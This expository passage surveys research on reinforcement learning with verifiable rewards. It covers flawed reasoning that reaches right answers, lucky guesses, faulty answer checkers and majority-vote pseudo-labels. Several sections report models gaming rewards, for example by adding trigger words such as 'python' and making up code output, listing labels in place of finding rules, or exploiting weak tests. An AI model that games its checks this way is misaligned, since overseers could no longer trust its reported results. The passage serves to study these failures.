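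Wen and colleagues also repeated the training themselves and examined the rationales as it progressed. The share of right answers with sound rationales rose from the first steps. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly on nearly every attempt, the judge still found flawed reasoning in a substantial fraction of the responses. Outcome reward can do little about these flaws, because once every rollout in a group has the right answer, all the advantages are zero, and training on that question doesn't correct any flawed reasoning that remains.

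An 8-billion-parameter judge can miss subtle errors, especially in fluent text. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that, on grade-school word problems, RLVR made reasoning steps more consistent with one another, particularly on problems the model learned to answer correctly. The paper warns that this consistency does not guarantee a valid solution. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that RLVR changes what models output without changing how they represent arithmetic errors internally. Neither result contradicts the theorem, which concerns only how often the policy writes sound rationales.

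### Flawed methods that usually succeed

The theorem describes the average flawed rationale, whereas GRPO rewards individual rollouts. Take *p* = 0.3, α = 0.95 and β = 0.2. The mean reward is 0.425 and the standard deviation is about 0.494, which gives these advantages:

| Rationale | If the answer is right | If the answer is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | +1.16 | −0.86 | +1.06 |
| Flawed | +1.16 | −0.86 | −0.46 |

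The average for flawed rationales is negative only because four out of five of them fail to reach the correct answer. Those that do reach it get +1.16, the same as sound rationales that reach it, and make up a third of all the rollouts that training reinforces.

If flawed rationales were all alike, this would do no lasting harm, because the failures would outweigh the successes. But a model can learn to prefer one flawed method to another. The theorem can be extended to cover this; the extension is a derivation made here, not a result from Wen and colleagues. Suppose there are several kinds of rationale, sound and flawed. Kind *k* makes up a share *sₖ* of the rollouts and reaches the right answer with probability *hₖ*, its hit rate. Then

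μ = Σ *sₖhₖ*, and the expected advantage of kind *k* is (*hₖ* − μ)/σ.

Training reinforces a kind of reasoning, sound or not, while its success rate is above the group mean. A flawed method that works half the time becomes more common while the policy succeeds less than half the time, then less common once the policy succeeds more often than that. A method that always works never has a negative advantage, because the mean reward can't exceed 1.

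This can go wrong if, for example, the flawed rationales above (70% of all rollouts) consist of a shortcut that always works (10%) and a variety of methods that work one time in 15 (60%). Their average success rate, β, is still 0.2. The unreliable methods have an expected advantage of −0.72, but the shortcut has +1.16, more than the +1.06 for sound reasoning.

Now suppose training removes the unreliable methods and leaves sound reasoning and the shortcut in their original ratio of three to one. The mean reward is then 0.9625. Sound reasoning's hit rate of 0.95 is below that mean, so its expected advantage is −0.07, compared with +0.20 for the shortcut. β has risen from 0.2 to 1 because the only flawed method left is the shortcut, which always reaches the correct answer. Training has therefore violated the theorem's assumption, which held at the start.

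In practice, a shortcut reaches the right answer more often on some questions than on others, and few shortcuts work on every question. Training is most likely to reinforce a bad method, such as the pupil's rule about minus signs, when the training questions are too similar to expose it.

Wen and colleagues also apply their argument about soundness to response length. They suggest that responses grow longer during RLVR because long rationales reach the right answer more often than short ones. The same argument applies to any feature of a rationale that correlates with right answers.

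In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B to check the reasoning behind three models' right answers, and it found flaws in 20–40% of them. When they then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with outcome reward, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at around 30%. If β were constant, this share should have fallen as sound reasoning became more common. Training may have kept the flawed methods that reach right answers and dropped the rest. The judge may also have wrongly flagged a steady proportion of sound solutions, since Ding and colleagues found that several other models tend to flag trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions.

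They also tried treating right answers reached by flawed reasoning as wrong. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first but ended up higher. This fits the derivation, in which a method that gets the right answer moderately often helps a weak policy, which has few better attempts to learn from, but holds back a stronger one.

Guessing is the simplest flawed method. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that on a four-choice question, random guessing would get about four rollouts right in a group of 16. If only one rollout is right, the policy has done worse than chance. GRPO still gives that rollout an advantage of 3.87, because it gives rare successes the most weight.

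They also classify 56% of the problems in a common mathematics training set as having answers from a limited range, such as small whole numbers. Their estimates for each type of answer imply that a blind guess would be right only about 1.5% of the time across the whole set, though a guess informed by the problem could do much better. Their remedy gives every accepted rollout the same weight, however rare success is, but a lucky guess still receives a positive advantage. The remedy raised a small model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 34.2% to 36.6%.

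A model can also guess after a long stretch of real but inconclusive reasoning. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) describes a way to find such guesses by keeping the first 90% of a rationale that led to the right answer and having the model rewrite the ending. If the reasoning had nearly established the answer, most new endings should reach it. With two 30-billion-parameter reasoning models, short rationales did badly on this test, which suggests that many had ended in a guess. Outcome reward reinforces all the text of such rationales, including the guess. Many rationales with wrong answers had also been on the way to a correct solution, and training would make their good steps less likely.

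### Miracle steps

Mang and colleagues studied what kinds of flawed reasoning remain after training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, with outcome reward, and had four annotators examine the reasoning behind its right answers to competition problems. The annotators identified six types of flaw, and some solutions contained several.

| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by *x* without checking that *x* isn't 0 | 34 |
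| Numerical coincidence | Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then concluding that a rule always holds | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct result after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true of the largest one | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Getting the sign of *x* wrong when only its size matters | 15 |

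One problem was to find all pairs of functions that satisfy a certain equation. The model tried two simple pairs and found that both led to contradictions. It then wrote down the correct pair, *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1, without deriving it. After checking only the case *n* = 1, it gave this pair as the only solution.

To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without a rationale and collected its 64 most likely answers. Depending on the benchmark, these included the correct answer for 33–73% of problems. They included it for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other types of flaw. By contrast, 64 blind guesses at an AIME answer, which is always a whole number from 0 to 999, would include the right one about 6% of the time.

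Mang and colleagues think the model memorised many of these answers during pre-training, though they acknowledge their evidence is only correlational. Some of the candidates look more like rough estimates. For an AIME question about the whole numbers up to 2024, the correct answer is 809, but the model's candidates included 1012, 506 and 1518, which are a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2024.

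Under either explanation, the model can reach the answer without relying on the written steps. (A later section discusses whether a rationale drives the answer at all.) If the answer comes from memory, this shortcut works on nearly every attempt at a training question the model remembers, so outcome reward does not discourage it. Recall is useless on a new question, however.

#### Rewarding reasoning with a rubric

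Mang and colleagues then replaced outcome reward with a score for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, wrote a rubric for each training problem, with criteria such as checking that a division is allowed or proving that no other solutions exist. A 4-billion-parameter reward model, trained on Gemini's scores, used the rubric to score each solution from 0 to 10.

Mang and colleagues measured the results with Verified Pass@N, which is equivalent to CoT-Pass@K but with Gemini as the judge. On AIME 2024, Verified Pass@1024 was 26.7% after training with outcome reward and 62.6% after training with rubrics, or roughly 8 and 19 of the 30 problems. The ordinary score also improved, so the gap between the two narrowed only from 31.2 to 21.3 points. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute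 to longer solutions with more room for small slips.

Gemini contributed to both the reward and the final judging, which could have favoured the rubric-trained model. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of human experts and found good agreement and no sign of such a bias. A more serious problem is that only the rubric-trained model received help from Gemini, a much stronger model. Some of the gain may therefore come from Gemini's mathematical knowledge rather than from rewarding reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that outcome reward leaves many flaws in place, but because it compares two trained models, it can't establish that outcome reward made the reasoning worse than it was before training. Also, 17.6% of the solutions to which the reward model gave full marks were flawed.

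### How often leading models do this

Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 hard questions. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25, or between 14% and 48% of each model's right answers.

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary questions. The researchers chose the 32 questions because their own small model had answered each one correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. This selected for questions on which a flawed method can succeed and a proper solution is hard to find. The test does show that stronger models can also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning.

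Measurements on 2026 models vary just as widely. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that reach the right answer by guessing, searching or recalling a formula instead of the reasoning the question was meant to test. Across leading models, they classified 8.2% to 44.1% of right answers this way, including 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 11.0% for Kimi K3. The rate was 2.2% on common mathematics problems, 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Some solutions were explicit about this, including one in which the model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing an answer.

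Ren and colleagues' definition of a shortcut covers more than flawed reasoning. In one of their examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size by taking a sixth root, tested the numbers nearby and multiplied the primes together until the product matched. They count this as a shortcut because the question was supposed to test number theory. But the rationale is sound in the terms used here, because a number has only one prime factorisation and the final multiplication therefore proves that the answer is right.

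The model judges that produced these rates also made mistakes. On a sample labelled by human experts, they caught only 61% of the shortcuts, so Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds. However, the paper's figures imply that the judges flagged about one in six of the solutions that the experts considered legitimate. The true rates could therefore be lower, especially for models with low reported rates.

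The problem looks much smaller in the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues labelled. Of the solutions with right answers, only two, or about 1%, had an argument for the answer that failed. In one, the model was asked whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when a mute is added to the bridge. It argued that a different quantity, an amplitude, would fall, and answered "down". The frequency does fall, because the mute adds mass. The rate is low partly because the questions in this study had exact answers that are hard to guess.

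### Repeated sampling

Right answers reached by flawed reasoning become a bigger problem as the number of attempts grows. If a flawed method reaches the right answer once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 72% chance of doing so at least once in 256 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,024. Pass@K would then count the problem as solved. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes a similar criticism and proposes measuring how many problems a model solves in at least a given fraction of its attempts.

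In a 2025 study, Wang, Yang and colleagues had people check solutions by hand and found that scoring only the final answer distorts the apparent gains from repeated sampling. Accuracy still rose with the number of attempts after they excluded flawed solutions, but it stayed below the automatic score throughout. They also compared Pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts is right, with a method in which a reward model picks the best attempt. Pass@N was far ahead by the automatic score, which suggested that a better way of picking solutions could improve accuracy a lot. Much of this lead disappeared when people checked the reasoning.

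Wang and colleagues conclude that self-improvement may have a lower ceiling than automatic scores suggest, because sampling many attempts and training on those with correct answers includes solutions that reach those answers through flawed reasoning. They did not test models trained to write long rationales, so the size of the effect in current reasoning models is uncertain.

### Losing correct solutions that training never sampled

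Training can also entrench a wrong answer without ever rewarding it. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) proposes this as an explanation for *pass@k inversion*, in which training helps a model solve more problems on its first attempt but fewer when it has many attempts.

Zhou treats the base model's attempts at a question as a mixture of two modes: a correct one, with probability *w*, and an incorrect one. If training could use every possible attempt, it would strengthen the correct mode however rare it was. In practice, each update uses a small group of G rollouts, and the chance that none of them is correct is

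(1 − *w*)^G.

If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, a group of eight samples has a 92% chance of containing no right answers. Every answer in such a group gets the same reward, so the group neither reinforces the wrong answers nor corrects them. Meanwhile, training on other questions changes the same network and makes the model more confident in its usual responses. The model can stop producing the right answer before training has sampled it often enough to reinforce it. It then can't solve a problem that it previously had a 92% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts.

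Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on olympiad problems, using three random seeds. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. The overall drop in pass@256 was small, but the loss was large on "boundary" problems, which the base model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has a reasonable chance of solving at least once in 256. On these problems, pass@256 fell by 39 points, and the trained model could no longer solve an average of 654 that the base model could. The exact number is uncertain because another table lists only about 201 lost problems overall, and the two counts may come from different sets.

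To test the explanation, Zhou changed how training treats risky questions, meaning those the base model failed in all eight attempts. For these questions, a penalty for moving away from the base model replaced the usual GRPO update. Losses on boundary problems fell from 654 to 91, and pass@256 rose to 73.0%. Pass@1 also rose, to 29.0%, so protecting the rare solutions did not lower first-attempt accuracy.

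The length of training also matters. In a single run, stopping after 300 updates instead of 1,000 gave the same pass@1 of 25.0% but reduced the loss on boundary problems from 39 points to 16. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which RLVR made some previously unsolvable problems solvable, mostly early on, but losses accumulated and eventually outweighed the gains. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when reasoning has improved on some problems. Restricting updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the base model's.

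It's not clear how much sound reasoning is lost in pass@k inversion. Zhou checked only final answers, so some of the rare solutions that disappeared may have been lucky guesses, as Wen and colleagues would predict. Losing those would do little harm. Measuring CoT-Pass@K on the boundary problems before and after training would help show whether the lost solutions were sound reasoning or lucky guesses.

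## Answer checkers that accept the same wrong answer every time

In the cases above, flawed reasoning earned a reward because its answer was right. It is worse when a checker accepts a wrong answer, because training then reinforces that answer. Ordinary code can make this mistake. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four programs that check mathematical answers. One rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. The program allows a relative error of 0.01%, which is exactly 1 when the correct answer is 10,000.

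A checker can also reject a right answer, which is called a *false negative*. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, reports that programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers in unexpected formats. Test suites for code more often err by accepting wrong programs.

Egashira and colleagues divide both kinds of mistake into random and systematic errors. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right. A checker might accept any wrong answer with a probability of 20%, independently for each rollout. Systematic errors depend on what the question or the output contains, as with the off-by-one answers above. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but can't learn to cause random ones, because nothing it writes makes them more likely. A checker's error rate can therefore change during training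 even though its code stays the same.

### Random errors and Youden's J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors affect GRPO. Their result depends on the true-positive rate (TPR), which is the chance that the checker accepts a right answer, and the false-positive rate (FPR), the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The difference is a statistic called Youden's J:

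J = TPR − FPR.

A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that ignores the answer has a J of 0. J is negative if the checker accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones.

Let *b* be the share of the policy's answers that are wrong. By the same calculation as in Wen and colleagues' theorem, with TPR, FPR and 1 − *b* in place of α, β and *p*, the advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In a simplified model with one right and one wrong answer, *b* changes at the rate

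d*b*/d*t* = −η (J/σ) *b*²(1 − *b*)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative.

Suppose 60% of the policy's answers to a question are wrong. Three checkers would give these average advantages:

| Checker | TPR | FPR | J | Right answers | Wrong answers |
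|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| Noisy | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.84 | −0.56 |
| Misleading | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.12 | +0.08 |

With the noisy checker, the difference between right and wrong answers shrinks from 2.04 to 1.40. Training still moves in the right direction, but at about 69% of the speed. With the misleading checker, training slowly makes wrong answers more common.

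Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and reversing some of the test results at random. The model solved 12.8% of validation problems before training. After 1,410 steps, it solved 20.8% with accurate rewards, 18.6% with J at 0.7, 13.4% with J at 0, and 0.16% with J at −0.1.

False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. With J at 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when they were all false positives. The formula suggests this is because σ at the starting accuracy is about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, which makes J/σ more than twice as large with only false negatives.

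The paper predicts that random checker errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, as long as J is positive. The experiment supports the claim about speed better than the claim about the final result, because the runs ended before accuracy levelled off. The prediction also assumes that training has no penalty for moving away from the original model. With such a penalty, the model settles at a point that depends on J, and longer training won't make up for the errors.

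Other experiments show that J is an imperfect guide even for random errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, even though J was 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning. In another study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 after training with completely random rewards, for which J is 0. The gain largely disappeared on newer problems. One explanation is that the model had seen the test questions during pre-training, but researchers still disagree about the cause.

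Real checker errors may not be independent. The rollouts in a group all answer the same question, often in the same format, so a checker that misreads the format may fail on all of them. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between checker errors in groups of eight. By a standard formula from survey statistics, such a group provides as much information about the errors as about 1.7 independent rollouts (8/(1 + 7 × 0.53)). Some of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of the question, which Xin did not separate from the effect of format.

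### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues built systematic errors into answer checkers to study their effects. The models had to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can mark these perfectly, so the researchers could track each model's true accuracy as well as its reward. They trained two models for 500 steps with each faulty checker, then tested them on 500 new sums.

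| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
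| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call the main outcomes *delay*, *plateau* and *collapse*. In a delay, the model's accuracy rises more slowly than it would with an accurate checker but ends up close to the same level. In a plateau, accuracy stops rising too early, and in a collapse, it falls.

Random errors mostly caused delays, though randomly rejecting half of all right answers still left OLMo at about 80%. Systematic false negatives also caused only delays, because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected answers containing the formatting symbol, the models stopped using it and went on learning. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language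 detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Systematic false positives did more lasting damage. When the checker accepted approximate answers, the models soon learned to give them. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer they produced. Nearly all rollouts then had the same reward, and learning stopped. In Rad and colleagues' terms, the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) had both reached about 1, so the difference between them, J, fell to about 0.

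#### Why "Certainly" caused a plateau and "python" a collapse

Both words were irrelevant to arithmetic, and the checker treated them the same way. But the models adopted the style of answer in which each word normally appears. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. They stopped improving because every answer now earned the reward. With "python", they wrote Python code and made up its output instead of calculating it, and training reinforced this habit until it replaced the arithmetic. For the sum above, one such answer was −33.054, when the correct answer is 79.637.

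Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger *t*:

C(*t*) = (1/|S_*t*|) Σ A\*(*y*).

Here S_*t* is the set of outputs *y* that contain the trigger, and A\* is the advantage that a perfect checker would give them. C is positive if outputs with the trigger are better than average and negative if they are worse. The researchers trained OLMo separately with about 60 three-word triggers, each of which appeared in 5–15% of its outputs at the start. These four are typical:

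| Trigger | Share of outputs at the start | C | Final accuracy | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase in correct sums |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase in correct sums |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the instructions without answering |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To solve sums without the phrase |

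A trigger with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, even if it was fairly rare at first, because it spread along with correct working. A trigger with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if it was common, but if it was rare, it tended to disappear before doing much harm.

This is why the initial error rate didn't predict the outcome. "To the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common at the start, yet one left the model at 68% and the other at 2%. In another test, the checker accepted approximate answers only on one side of the correct value. This stricter rule lowered the initial error rate but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward now pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

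J has the same limitation. Suppose 20% of a policy's outputs are right, and another 5% are wrong but contain a trigger. The checker accepts both groups and rejects the rest. FPR is then 5/80, or about 6%, and J is 0.94. By Rad and colleagues' formula, learning should proceed at almost full speed, but the formula assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Here, outputs with the trigger always earn the reward, while the others earn it 21% of the time. Training therefore favours the trigger, just as it favoured the shortcut that always reached the right answer in the previous section.

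The checker must also accept the trigger reliably. When it accepted "python" only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and learned almost normally. At 80%, training was much slower but didn't end in complete collapse. The model also has to produce the trigger during training, so an instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" was unaffected. The main pattern held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

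When an accurate checker was used for every tenth step, most plateaus became temporary delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for half the steps. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### A comparison using real code tests

Egashira and colleagues chose their triggers, whereas Zhang studied flaws already present in the widely used MBPP test suite. MBPP is a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and a later project, MBPP+, supplies about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct to write programs that passed the original tests in one condition and the extra tests in the other. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training tasks, five random seeds and 400 GRPO steps. Zhang preregistered the method and success criterion for the main comparison.

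The choice of tests made little difference to what the models could do. On 292 held-out tasks, graded with the extra tests, models trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained on the original tests (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). This met the preregistered criterion of ruling out a loss of 1.5 points or more from using the original tests.

Training reward, however, was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, partly because they accepted wrong programs. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and judged that 47.57% were actually wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because the cases cluster in certain tasks. Most of the others failed because of faulty extra tests, ambiguous tasks or time limits. For example, one task asks for the length of the longest run of capital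 letters in a string. A bug in the reference solution set the expected answer for "Aaa" to 0 in the extra tests, when the correct answer is 1.

The small gap on held-out tasks doesn't rule out a meaningful loss. Training raised accuracy by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks, so a loss just under the 1.5-point limit would have wiped out more than half of the gain. Zhang acknowledges that the experiment couldn't reliably detect a true gap between 0.2 and 1.5 points. Training on the original tests did 1.6 points worse on the 47 held-out tasks where those tests were weakest, which suggests possible harm. But five tasks accounted for 60% of that difference, and a second family of models showed the opposite pattern.

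### Selecting existing errors or learning new ones

Training on the original tests could have made the wrong programs more common. When right and wrong programs in a group both pass, the reward favours neither. But in about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage in those groups went to wrong programs.

Zhang found no sign that the policy learned to exploit false positives. Their share of the reward reached its long-run level in the first few steps and didn't grow. The policy didn't settle on a single trick either. On the task that produced the most false positives, all 55 of the truly wrong programs were different. A search for code that cheated the tests found none.

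The most direct evidence comes from models that hadn't been through this training. Zhang identified 11 tasks on which trained models kept earning rewards for a characteristic wrong output, then sampled programs for the same tasks from the original models. On 9 of the 11 tasks, the characteristic output was at least as common among sampled programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones as it was after training. (Other ways of averaging across models give 7 or 10.) Among all the sampled programs, it was less common than in the trained models' rewarded errors. The weak tests were therefore mostly selecting mistakes that the models already made before training.

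These mistakes can still count as entrenched errors, because training kept rewarding them. Zhang tested for growth again in 800-step runs with two other small models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, and found none. The DeepSeek-Coder result is fairly strong, but the Llama runs would probably have missed a rise of about four points. All the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained on short tasks. A larger model, or one trained for much longer, might learn to exploit the tests in ways these models didn't.

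### Predicting where training will reward wrong code

If the model already writes the wrong programs before training, it should be possible to find them in advance. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the original model and ran both sets of tests on them. A task's *leakiness* is the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the extra ones. For example, if ten programs pass the original tests and four of those fail the extra tests, the leakiness is 0.4.

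This audit predicted quite well which tasks would have false positives rewarded in training. Across 216 tasks, the rank correlation between a task's leakiness and its later share of false positives was 0.80, or 0.79 after allowing for difficulty. On the 77 tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The correlation was 0.81 for DeepSeek-Coder and 0.70 for Llama.

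The audit takes little compute because it needs no training, and it shows which tests to repair first. Repairing the tests for 18 tasks would remove about half of the false positives, although some of the faults are in the extra tests. The audit is less reliable on hard tasks. If only four of the 16 samples pass the original tests and none of those four fail the extra ones, the measured leakiness is 0, but the true value could be as high as 0.6. The audit predicts where wrong code will earn rewards, but not how much the model's performance will drop as a result.

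Such an audit needs a second source of information about correctness, here the extra tests. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show that such a source is generally needed, since the data available during ordinary training is usually not enough to identify the errors a checker accepts, or to guarantee reducing them without also losing right answers. They audit some outputs and use the results to correct the training signal. In their experiments, which include a language model, this reduced accepted errors and increased correctness even when the audits covered only part of the data.

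### Why one experiment found collapse and the other almost no harm

The two experiments differ in how widely a trick works. Writing "python" earned a reward on every sum, so thousands of rollouts reinforced the same habit. The gaps in MBPP's tests vary from task to task, so a wrong program that passes the three tests for one task will usually fail the tests for the next. Gupta and Joshi draw a similar distinction across the studies they reviewed. Training often ends in a plateau or collapse when the policy can learn to trigger the checker's errors, but the damage tends to be gradual or limited when it can't.

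Widely useful tricks also occur outside deliberately faulty checkers. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that asks models to find a general rule but checks only whether they label the examples correctly. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding the rule, on up to 74% of hard tasks for one model. (Language models used as judges can have similar weaknesses, which a later section covers.)

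Conversely, errors tied to individual questions can do real harm. In another study they review, researchers replaced correct answers in the key with the model's own wrong answers. Replacing 10% of them lowered the average score across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. A wrong key is more damaging than a weak code test because it rejects the right answer as well as accepting a wrong one. On such a question J is negative, so training pushes the policy towards a mistake it already tends to make.

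Conditional advantage may also help explain Zhang's result. A program that passes three tests is often nearly right, so these false positives may come from better-than-average attempts, though Zhang didn't measure this. If they do, Egashira and colleagues' findings would predict a plateau at worst. Zhang's code training also had less learning to disrupt, since even the better tests added only two or three points, whereas an accurate checker raised accuracy on the sums from about 20% to 90%.

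The experiments also used different tasks and models, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. One way to find out would be to give the arithmetic checker a different flaw for each question, or add a single trigger to all the MBPP tests, while keeping everything else the same.

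## Using the majority answer as the answer key

Unlike the faulty checkers above, some training methods use no answers or tests from outside the model. The model answers each question many times, and its most common answer becomes a *pseudo-label*, which training uses in place of a known correct answer. If the model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, the pseudo-label is wrong and training treats the mistake as correct.

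### How majority-vote training works

Zuo and colleagues introduced *test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL) in 2025. It trains a model on the unlabelled questions of the test it is about to take. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same reward on ordinary training questions and called the method self-rewarded training. The reward for a rollout y is

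r(y) = 1 if answer(y) = majority answer, and 0 otherwise.

The rest of training works as it does with an answer key, and finding the majority answer adds little computation because reinforcement learning needs a group of rollouts anyway.

The method can work because a vote is often more accurate than a single attempt. Suppose a model gets a question right 20% of the time, and no single wrong answer makes up more than 5% of its attempts. A vote among 64 attempts will nearly always pick the right answer. Training on that answer can then raise the model's accuracy on the question from 20% to almost 100%, just as training on a real answer key would.

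Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of competition problems and tested it on other competitions. With each training set, its peak accuracy was about double the original model's. For two of the sets, this roughly matched the accuracy from training with the actual answer key. For the third and hardest, a set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it was about 75% of the accuracy from training with the answer key.

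*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, rose with TTRL from 7.7% to 15.8% on AIME 2024 and from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500.

### What the early gains mean

A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the model learned any mathematics from the votes. Shao and colleagues showed in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that even random rewards can raise some models' scores. One of those models was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Shafayat and colleagues used for all their experiments, so some of their early gain might have appeared with any reward.

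Some of the gain probably comes from learning to present answers properly. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22% of the hardest. Accuracy that depends so little on difficulty suggests that many failures had a cause other than difficulty, such as answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read. After TTRL, the model solved 95% of the easiest problems but only 47% of the hardest.

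Majority voting also helps models outside the Qwen family, though by varying amounts. Liao and colleagues report that TTRL raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with majority voting on questions separate from the test, and its score rose only from 44.4% to 48.4%, about the same gain as training with an answer key. One likely reason for the difference is that TTRL trains on the test questions themselves.

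### How a wrong majority grows

In the earlier example, (−8) − (−5), suppose 40% of a policy's rollouts give the right answer, −3, and the other 60% all give −13. If the group is large enough, −13 wins the vote. Training then rewards the rollouts that ended in −13 and penalises those that ended in −3, so −13 is more common in the next round and wins by a larger margin.

The table shows this loop, assuming each round multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5. The last column shows training with an accurate key under the same assumption.

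| Round | Average reward from voting | Accuracy with voting | Accuracy with an accurate key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| 3 | 77% | 23% | 60% |
| 4 | 84% | 16% | 69% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% | 77% |

Anyone watching only the reward would think training was going well. Recovery becomes harder as the right answer gets rarer. If only one rollout in a group of eight reaches the right answer, −3, its advantage is −2.65, so training suppresses that answer as strongly as an accurate key would reinforce it.

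#### Why more samples don't help

Taking more votes might seem an obvious remedy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show why it can make matters worse. They consider questions with two possible answers and separate two sources of error:

- B is 1 if the policy's most probable answer is wrong, and 0 if it is right.
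- V is the chance that a vote among *m* rollouts picks a different answer from the policy's most probable one.

The chance that the pseudo-label is wrong is then

U = B + (1 − 2B)V.

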